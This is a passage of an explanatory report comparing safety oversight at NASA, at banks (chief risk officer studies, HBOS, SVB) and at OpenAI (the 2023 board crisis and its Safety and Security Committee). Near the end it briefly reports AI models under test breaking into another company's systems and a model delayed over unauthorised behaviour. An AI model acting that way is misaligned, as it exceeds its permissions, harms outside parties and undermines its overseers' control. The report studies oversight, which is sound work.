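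Starliner looks like a case of neglect. The investigators found that NASA took a "hands-off" approach to Boeing, and that Boeing relied on subcontractors without enough oversight. Each had some reason to think the organisation below it was doing the detailed work. However, NASA chose this kind of contract deliberately, and it is difficult to tell whether the weak oversight came from a belief that others were checking or simply from a shortage of information.

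STS-121 fits the point about bigger risks more closely. Griffin said he would have had to think harder about launching without the station as a refuge and a rescue shuttle in preparation. NASA had arranged these to protect crews from foam, and they became part of the case for flying with foam that its own engineers considered unacceptable. The crew may still have been safer than before, so the decision wasn't necessarily a mistake, but NASA gave up some of the added safety to keep to its schedule.

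Sagan's argument supports giving each checker a distinct job and their own data. It gives less support to removing checkers, unless there is evidence that they have become less careful.

### The Artemis II heat shield

Orion, the capsule NASA built to take astronauts to the Moon, first flew there in late 2022 on Artemis I, an uncrewed mission. Its heat shield should have charred and worn away evenly on the return, but chunks of charred material broke off in more than 100 places. The capsule for Artemis II, which was to carry four people, already had a similar shield attached.

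In December 2024, NASA announced its explanation for the cracking in Orion's heat shield. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then descended again. Between the two dips, gas formed inside the hot shield material, could not escape and built up enough pressure to crack it. Engineers had reproduced the cracking in ground tests, and an independent review team accepted their explanation. NASA decided to keep the shield and change the return path to shorten the period in which gas could build up. Temperature readings from Artemis I suggested that a crew would have been unharmed.

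Charles Camarda, a heat shield specialist and former astronaut who had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, thought this unsafe. He believed NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it on a new path, and was repeating the reasoning that had led to the shuttle accidents. The objection is serious because reproducing a failure is easier than calculating when the next one will happen. NASA replied that it was not relying on that prediction alone, since its engineers had also studied the loss of much more of the shield and found that the structure beneath would still protect the crew.

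Camarda had left NASA, so he could not file a formal dissent. In January 2026 Isaacman, a few weeks into the job, invited him and another former astronaut with doubts, Danny Olivas, to question the engineers at headquarters, with reporters in the room. Olivas came away satisfied, but Camarda did not. Isaacman confirmed the decision to fly, and in April Artemis II went round the Moon and brought its crew home safely. Camarda got a real hearing for his warning because the administrator chose to offer one, but by then replacing the shield would have meant a long delay.

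### The chief engineer's second job

On 22 May 2026 NASA announced that Amit Kshatriya, its associate administrator and most senior civil servant, would also be its chief engineer. NASA (2026) said the change would reinforce its "technical backbone" and ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". NASA intended the wider reorganisation to deliver missions faster.

```
Administrator: Jared Isaacman
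├── Associate administrator and chief engineer: Amit Kshatriya
│   └── Directors of NASA's centres
└── Human spaceflight: Lori Glaze
    ├── Low Earth orbit: Dana Weigel (space station, Starliner)
    ├── Moon Base: Carlos García-Galán
    └── Artemis: Jeremy Parsons
```

On paper, the new arrangement largely keeps technical authority separate from the programmes, as the Columbia board wanted. The directorates that run the programmes now report to Isaacman, while the centres still report to Kshatriya, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026).

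The chief engineer also gains rank. Scolese could only advise in 2006, but Kshatriya oversees the directors of the centres that employ most of NASA's engineers. A centre engineer who objects to a programme's plan now has a chief engineer who outranks the programme's managers. Scott Pace, a former NASA official who now directs a space policy institute, told SpacePolicyOnline that the reorganisation as a whole "looks reasonable".

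But the associate administrator is supposed to help the whole agency meet its goals, which makes Kshatriya less independent than a chief engineer with no other job. He also ran the Moon programme before his promotion in 2025, so he may now have to judge some of his own decisions. The pressure to fly Starliner came partly from the agency-wide aim of having two spacecraft, and separating the chief engineer from one programme does not remove that kind of pressure.

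The change also shortens the route for dissent. Under NASA's rules, the administrator delegates technical authority to the associate administrator, who delegates it to the chief engineer. Two senior people could therefore hear an engineering dispute before it reached the administrator, but Kshatriya now holds both posts. The administrator, who hears the final appeal, has become the direct superior of the people running the programmes. Kshatriya must also find time for the technical work while managing NASA's centres. The safety and medical authorities remain separate routes, since NASA announced no change to them.

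Starliner's next flights will test the new arrangement. By June NASA had revised the rules on who decides what during its commercial crew missions, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*. In September it planned to fly the capsule with cargo by December and with astronauts no earlier than 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026). Weigel, a former manager of the space station, now oversees both the station and the commercial crew programme. That should prevent another dispute over who is in charge. It also puts the station's staff, who were among the objectors in 2024, under the same manager as the programme they objected to.

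## Bank chief risk officers and the crisis of 2007 to 2009

Submarines, shuttles and wartime bombers differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much an adviser's rank or reporting line mattered in each case. Banks are easier to compare because the collapse in American house prices from 2007 hit hundreds of them at once, and they differed in where they had placed their risk officers. Listed American banks must also publish what their best-paid executives earn, and they have a share price for every trading day. Researchers can therefore compare many organisations statistically instead of studying one disaster at a time.

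### What a chief risk officer does

A chief risk officer adds up the risks a bank takes across all its businesses. The mortgage department and the bond traders each see mainly their own exposure. The risk officer's staff estimate what the whole bank would lose if, say, house prices fell by a fifth, propose limits and report any department that exceeds them. The total can surprise managers. In 2008 Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that managers at some firms knew about the subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) on their books but had not realised that they were also exposed through complex securities and separate investment vehicles.

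The chief risk officer's power varies a good deal. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some risk departments that wanted an influential voice in business decisions and others that wanted risk built into how the bank measured performance. Under Swiss rules, as set out in KPMG's *FINMA circular 2017/01*, only the bank's governing body can appoint or remove the officer. Many smaller banks have no chief risk officer. Bank Director's *When do you need a chief risk officer* reports that 54 per cent of banks in its 2026 survey had one.

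Risk officers, like NASA's engineers, can struggle to get their warnings heeded. Traders and executives earn bonuses on investments that make money in most years and occasionally lose a great deal, so heeding a warning usually costs them money and rarely looks justified. David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to alert his superiors to the danger of subprime lending before the crisis but could not restrain them.

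### An index of the risk officer's strength

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. They read the companies' annual filings from 1994 to 2009 and recorded six things about each bank in each year:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
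- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's

They combined these items into one score by principal component analysis, which weights them so that the score captures as much of the variation among banks as possible. This kept the researchers' opinions out of the weights, but an item can get a large weight just because it tends to accompany the others, even if it does nothing to reduce risk.

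The average score was about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Just before the crisis, Wells Fargo had the highest score, 1.27, and Citigroup had 0.48. Corus Bankshares, a Chicago property lender that failed in 2009, had the lowest, 0.14.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's risk as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days of the year, about a dozen days. This measure averaged 4.7 per cent. They then estimated how a bank's risk varied with its score from the previous year, allowing for the bank's size, profits, loans and capital.

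```
One standard deviation higher on the index = 0.282

Comparing different banks (coefficient −0.009):
  0.282 × 0.009 = 0.25 percentage points
  average fall on the worst days: 4.7% → about 4.45%

Comparing each bank with itself over time (coefficient −0.022):
  0.282 × 0.022 = 0.62 percentage points
  average fall on the worst days: 4.7% → about 4.1%
```

Banks with clearly stronger risk functions therefore had share price falls on bad days that were 5 to 13 per cent smaller. The link was stronger in the crisis, when the coefficient on a bank's earlier score was −0.029. Wells Fargo scored 0.79 more than Citigroup, so if the two had been otherwise alike, Wells Fargo's shares would have fallen about 2.3 percentage points less on an average bad day. Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. In ordinary years, their share returns were no better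 than other banks', so shareholders had little reason to demand a strong risk officer before the crisis.

Ellul and Yerramilli's most useful test for the question of rank split the index into two measures, the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight. In the crisis, higher pay went mainly with better profits, while better oversight went with fewer bad loans and smaller falls on bad days. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure alone had a statistically significant link with risk. Promoting the officer may therefore achieve little if nobody on the board understands the officer's reports or the board meets too rarely to hear them.

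### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, directly tested whether the chief risk officer's reporting line mattered. They expected a chief executive who wanted growth to neglect warnings from a subordinate whose job was to limit it. They compared the share returns of 85 of the larger American banks from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank in the group lost 26 per cent of its value.

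Banks whose risk officer reported to the board did 24 percentage points better than the rest, after allowing for differences in size, capital and other features. Banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did 28 points worse. Applied to the average bank, these estimates look like this:

| Risk officer's reporting line | Number of banks | Value of $100 of shares after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
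| To the board | 7 | $98 |
| To the chief executive | 6 | $46 |
| Neither recorded | 72 | $74 |

The effect is probably too large to be believed. It rests on 13 banks, so one unusual bank could shift a group's average by ten points or more. The researchers also could not find a valid way to rule out hidden differences between the groups. The direction of the result is plausible, and it was the same when they measured profits instead of share returns, but its size is unreliable.

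The findings on rank and committees come from more banks. Having the risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference to share returns among these 85 banks or in a larger group of 372. Among the 85, simply having a risk committee went with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 went with returns about 5 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the 31 points, and the average committee met about four times.

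Banks with more independent outside directors also did no better in the crisis, and did worse in some of the tests. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. Directors who are independent of the chief executive can still want the profits that heeding a warning would reduce.

### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

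A cautious bank may both empower its risk officer and take less risk, even if the officer has no effect on how much risk it takes. Ellul and Yerramilli took this objection seriously, and some of their own evidence supports it. Banks that suffered badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen those functions any more than other banks did. This suggests that some banks had a lasting preference for risk.

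Selection can also work the other way, because a company in trouble needs a risk officer more, and this would make risk officers look less useful than they are. *CROs mean more debt, says study* describes research by Robert Hoyt and André Liebenberg on 26 American companies, which suggested that a new chief risk officer might be a sign of weakness. Ellul and Yerramilli likewise found higher scores at banks with less capital and at those whose chief executives gained more from volatile share prices.

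The link between a strong risk officer and lower risk held when each bank was compared with itself over time, so constant differences in culture can't explain it. A change in culture still could explain it, because a new, more careful chief executive might hire a strong risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year.

To separate the effect of a strong risk function from a bank's own caution, Ellul and Yerramilli used the amount by which other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A bank that followed its peers would have a higher score partly for reasons unrelated to its own caution. When they used only the part of the score explained by peers' changes, a stronger risk function was still associated with lower risk, but the result was only weakly significant. The method assumes that banks of similar size had nothing else in common that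 affected their later risk, which is doubtful because they often do similar business. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that strong risk officers restrained risk and that cautious banks also chose them, and that it was very difficult to separate the two effects.

### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, came closer to an experiment. The act and its later rules required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some large banks already had both, while others had to create them whether or not they were cautious.

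*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to create a risk committee or appoint a chief risk officer with the change at banks that already complied. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, but it fell no further at the banks that had to create a committee. At banks that had to appoint a risk officer, risk ended up higher than if it had changed as it did at the banks that already complied. The difference was nearly a quarter of the typical level of risk.

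That increase is weak evidence against risk officers. Only four banks had to appoint one, and the researchers compared them with 19 that already had one. Risk had risen more at those 19 during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards, which would make the other four look worse. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the increase was no longer significant.

The finding of no benefit is better supported. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary by the same researchers with data up to 2018, reports 120 versions of the test. Of these, 83 per cent showed no clear effect, 14 per cent showed significantly higher risk, and 3 per cent showed significantly lower risk, about what chance alone would produce.

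These results conflict less with Ellul and Yerramilli's findings than they seem to. These results concern whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index also measured the officer's pay and how attentive the board was. The Dodd-Frank rules required the officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether this happened. A bank could have complied by giving someone the title but no influence. Degl'Innocenti, Zhou and Zhou (2023), in *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank act*, suggest that risk functions at complex banks became weaker and less independent after the law.

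*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* likewise found that banks that set up risk committees voluntarily had lower risk, especially if the members had expertise in risk, while banks that were legally required to set them up saw no reduction. In interviews, the researchers found that committees did challenge managers, but that tasks required by regulators left them less room to do so. Perhaps only cautious banks volunteer, or perhaps a committee works only where managers want its advice. In either case, regulators cannot expect the same benefit from ordering a reluctant bank to create a committee.

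### Risk officers who favoured more risk

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that chief risk officers increased one kind of risk. In their study of large American banks from 1995 to 2010, banks that appointed a risk officer later held more of the new, complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

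The first reason they give is that risk officers wanted the bank to earn as much as possible for the risk it took, so they saw unused room below a limit as waste. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk officers thought "this margin for error didn't serve shareholders", and that they promoted derivatives as a way to raise risk to the limit. The second is that appointing a risk officer may also have made other managers feel free to worry less, one of the dangers Scott Sagan saw in extra safeguards.

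Ellul and Yerramilli studied many of the same years and reached a more favourable conclusion, partly because they measured a different outcome. A risk officer could encourage derivatives trading and still prevent some of the worst losses. But if Pernell and colleagues are right, a bank can give its risk officer rank and access without getting someone who wants to limit risk. The six items in the index don't cover what the officer believed the job was for.

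### HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until late 2004. By his own account, he told the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture had outrun its controls, and the finance director kept this out of the minutes. The chief executive, James Crosby, then dismissed him. Moore said his replacement was a sales manager with no experience of risk management. Crosby denied dismissing him because of the warnings, and an investigation that HBOS commissioned from KPMG, its own auditor, supported the bank.

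HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed a takeover and a government rescue. Moore gave his account to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, and Crosby, by then deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator, resigned. Moore had been right that HBOS was growing too fast for its controls, but he was mainly concerned about sales to ordinary customers, whereas most of the losses came from lending to companies, especially in property. He could speak to the board, but the chief executive whose strategy he was criticising could still remove him. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that HBOS's risk department had low status, and that its successive heads lacked experience in risk and hoped for promotion elsewhere in the bank.

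Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had no chief risk officer for about eight months from April 2022. It had more than $200 billion in assets, far above the size at which American rules required one. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose that year. A new chief risk officer had been in the job for about ten weeks when the bank failed in March 2023, after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits.

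The vacancy cannot have caused the original mistake, because the bank had bought most of the bonds before 2022, but it may have made the mistake harder to correct. The bank's models had repeatedly shown it exceeding its limit on interest-rate risk. In April 2022 managers changed the models' assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which made the problem look smaller. An independent risk officer might have objected. But the bank had also exceeded the limit while it had a risk officer, and government supervisors knew of weaknesses and did not force it to fix them in time.

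Banks with a chief risk officer can still suffer large losses. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase, which had one of the highest scores on the index before the crisis, lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012 despite having both a risk officer and a board risk committee.

### Applying the results to rarer accidents

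Ellul and Yerramilli used share prices to obtain nearly 1,000 yearly measurements of risk from 72 banks, most of which never failed. Rockets and chemical plants have no equivalent measure, so researchers may have to wait for accidents. Suppose an ordinary plant has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and a stronger safety officer reduces that chance by 13 per cent, the larger of the two estimates for banks in the full period. Researchers would need about 86,000 years of operation from plants with a stronger officer, and as many from ordinary plants, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. Even if the officer halved the risk, they would need about 4,700 years from each group.

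Every copy of a program has the same faults, so a million installations that run without incident are not a million independent tests. They reveal little about a fault that appears only in conditions none of them has yet met.

Researchers could instead count near misses, such as burned O-rings or overdue repairs, which are much more common than accidents. But the organisation itself records them. A stronger safety office may find more of them, which would make a safer plant look more dangerous. Managers who control the office can also reclassify them, as NASA did with foam. To compare organisations fairly, an outsider would have to define a near miss and check the records.

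Bank decisions also differ from launch decisions because a bank can heed a warning in part. It can sell a tenth of a risky investment, for example, and give up only part of the profit. An engineer who doubts a seal usually has to ask for the whole launch to wait, so the same rank and reporting line may give an engineer less influence than a risk officer. The Navy's engineers had an option closer to the bank's, because a submarine with minor faults could still operate under a depth limit.

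## OpenAI's board and its safety committee

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, which no bank risk officer can do. OpenAI's directors dismissed theirs in November 2023. Within five days he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were set to lose their seats.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It later added a for-profit company to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. They had no duty to make money for investors. On paper, they had rank, independence and a veto over anything the company did.

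### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned that day. In its public statement, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

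Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left with them, California Insider reported. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed.

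Much of what we know about the directors' reasons for removing Altman comes from a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has a rival AI company, accused its leaders of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich themselves. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The suit was not about Altman's removal, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right.

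### What the directors had not heard

Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. This would have seemed less serious at the time than it does now, because OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview of a kind of model it already sold, and hardly anyone there expected it to become famous.

The other complaints concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the panel had approved three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

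At about the same time, Microsoft tried out a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the panel had evaluated it. According to Hagey, the directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a long board meeting. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the Indian release at the trial. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model was very risky, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" for more powerful ones.

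McCauley's testimony was more damaging to Altman. According to Sarkariforms, she said he had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, before its launch in India. Reports of the trial disagree about which model was involved and may have merged two separate incidents. In either case, a model could avoid the panel's review because someone released it, or proposed to, without asking for one.

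McCauley also said that Sutskever had sent her dozens of pages of examples of Altman's behaviour. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. OpenAI's new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

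These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The four directors had complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, and none had claimed that a particular model was about to hurt people. They were part-time and had no staff to check what he said, so when they stopped trusting the chief executive, they lost their main source of information.

### Why legal power was not enough

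The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone stay and work for his replacement. An AI company consists largely of its researchers, its computers and its models. Microsoft supplied the computers, had a licence to use the models and was offering to hire the researchers, so the board would have controlled very little if the staff had left.

The employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. Many staff were loyal to him too, and it is hard to say whether loyalty or money mattered more.

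Scientists forced Lindemann off Britain's air defence committee in 1936 by resigning, but at OpenAI the people the organisation could not replace sided with the chief executive.

The board made its position worse by saying so little. It was asking hundreds of people to give up a lot of money for reasons it would not disclose. Staff who might have cared about a skipped safety review did not hear of one that weekend. Even Sutskever and Murati, who had both complained about Altman, signed the letter calling for the board to resign. The directors may have kept quiet to protect their sources or to avoid a lawsuit. A fuller explanation might not have saved them, since the share sale would still have been in danger.

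They had also chosen the most drastic step available. The committee that OpenAI created six months later can take the smaller step of holding back one model.

### A committee with the chief executive on it

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, just after the company had begun training its next major model. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. According to OpenAI (2024), its original members were four directors, including Altman, the chief executive, and five of the company's technical and policy experts, so six of the nine worked for the company they were reviewing.

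As a result of the review, OpenAI announced on 16 September that the safety committee would become an independent committee of the board, without Altman as a member. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

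The new committee, "along with the full board", would oversee model launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns (OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024)). The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before each major release. The committee would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams, a second source of information that the directors of 2023 had mostly lacked.

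### The agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company that could raise money more easily. Because OpenAI is based in California and registered in Delaware, it needed the attorneys general of both states, who supervise charities there, not to object. In October 2025 both agreed, on conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, and that stake was then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

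The committee stayed with the Foundation. A signed memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) lists the committee's powers, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar ones.

| Part of authority | What the agreements provide |
|---|---|
| Veto | The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release |
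| Access | The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive whatever information the company's directors regularly receive |
| Independence | The chair may not be a director of the company. On safety and security, committee members and company directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits |
| Burden of proof | A contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security |
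| Staff and tools | The company must provide reasonable help free of charge, including its employees and models. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides |

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change was that outsiders could now enforce those powers. California can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. No public official had such an agreement to enforce in 2023, when the board lost its fight with the staff.

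It is unclear whether OpenAI or its safety committee has the burden of proof. If the company needs approval before each release, it has to satisfy the committee. But if it may go ahead unless the committee objects, Kolter and his colleagues have to make the case against release, as Frances Kelsey had to when unanswered drug applications were approved automatically. The contract, which OpenAI has not published, presumably specifies which rule applies.

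It is also unclear whether the veto covers testing. The agreements explicitly let the committee halt releases, but the models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were still being tested, so blocking their release would have come too late. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and its approval right may cover such tests, depending on how the contract defines "safety and security". OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

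### Who sits on both boards

For most of the following year, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two new directors joined both boards in July 2026.

That changed on 9 September, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and helped to develop one of the main methods for training chatbots. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he is only a non-voting observer on the company's. Assuming that the committee's four earlier members had all stayed, the result was this:

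```
OpenAI Foundation board: 11 directors
├── Also directors of the company (9)
│   ├── On the committee:      D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman
│   └── Not on the committee:  Altman, Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann,
│                              Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince
└── Foundation only (2)
    └── On the committee:      Kolter (chair), Christiano
```

Three of the five committee members also help run the company whose releases they may have to stop. They must ignore its profits when deciding safety matters, but directors who also approve its sales forecasts may find that difficult. D'Angelo has a further tie, because Quora is a large customer of OpenAI.

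Christiano's appointment seems to meet Delaware's requirement that at least two of the Foundation's directors be off the company's board within a year. California's wording differs slightly, requiring "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the non-profit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, when OpenAI signed the memorandum, one of the directors serving then would have to leave the company's board. In its announcement, the Foundation mentions both agreements but does not claim that the appointment fulfils this condition.

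Christiano's views will probably make other board members uncomfortable. On the day he joined, Christiano (2026) estimated in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI was 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He called these figures subjective. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

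### Two requests for delay

In November 2025 O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever had to halt or change a release. Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. He later answered under oath at the Musk trial. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said (transcript of 12 May 2026, quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

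The report by Not For Private Gain calls the testimony encouraging, even though the coalition campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and so had no motive to make the committee look effective. The testimony also weakens a criticism from Weissman, an opponent of the restructuring. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

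The two delays count as heeded warnings, since each held up a release. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed, what was wrong with them or how long the delays lasted. Those details matter because a three-month delay over a dangerous ability would show that the committee can cost the company a lot of money, whereas a three-day wait for a missing test result would be routine. OpenAI's managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

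GPT-6 Astra was a harder case. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release, and it had decided that Astra might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach "critical", the framework's highest level. The framework did not yet set out safeguards for that level. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would add them and slow its training in the meantime, but it had not updated the framework by the start of September, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's tests, on 3 September and released Astra that week.

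A Chinese news report, CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), notes that the committee had the final say on Astra's release. The committee must have cleared the model or at least chosen not to stop it, but neither Kolter nor OpenAI appears to have explained how it reached that decision. It had no written safeguards to compare the model with, which gave it more freedom to refuse the release but less to cite in support of a refusal.

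A few weeks later OpenAI delayed Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It announced the delay on 28 September, days after pausing the training of its most advanced models, and said it was holding the model back because its researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

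OpenAI credited its researchers, not the committee, with this delay. The committee may still have influence, because managers who expect a refusal have good reason to fix a model before they submit it. An effective veto may therefore rarely be used, so the number of formal delays is a poor measure of the committee's influence unless OpenAI also discloses what the committee reviewed and what changed before the review.

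### Part-time members and borrowed staff

All the committee's members are part-time. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs a company, and Christiano is still an adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models. Christiano has agreed to stay out of all model evaluations there, and out of anything involving OpenAI. Two new Astra models in a month would give the members a lot to read alongside their other work.

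Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and by September it still had no chief executive. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, who signed the report, had told O'Brien the previous autumn that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee if it could hire staff.

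Asked whether OpenAI's non-profit had its own safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the non-profit and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization". A second laboratory at the non-profit would indeed make little sense. The safety committee can also call on the company's employees, who know the models far better than a new hire would. But the company's managers decide those employees' pay and promotion, and NASA's shuttle safety staff were in a similar position before the loss of Columbia. Even two or three analysts on the non-profit's payroll could read the raw test results and tell Kolter what a briefing had left out.

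OpenAI has answered few of these criticisms directly. It did not reply when CalMatters asked in 2025 how it would protect the Foundation's independence, or when reporters asked in September 2026 for Kolter's views on that summer's incidents. The Foundation came closest to a reply when it announced Christiano's appointment. It described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

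The committee's other source of information, its contact with the safety teams, may have become less reliable. By October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two other oversight groups, they wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. They said that they had worked within the company's norms and that employees no longer knew what was allowed. They are not neutral about their own dismissal, but if they are even partly right, employees could keep warnings from the committee even if no one in management blocked them.

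In November OpenAI began a pilot programme that lets four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their staff do not depend on OpenAI's managers for promotion, so they could give the committee a more independent view than the employees it borrows from OpenAI. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

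## OpenAI's safety teams and the warnings before July 2026

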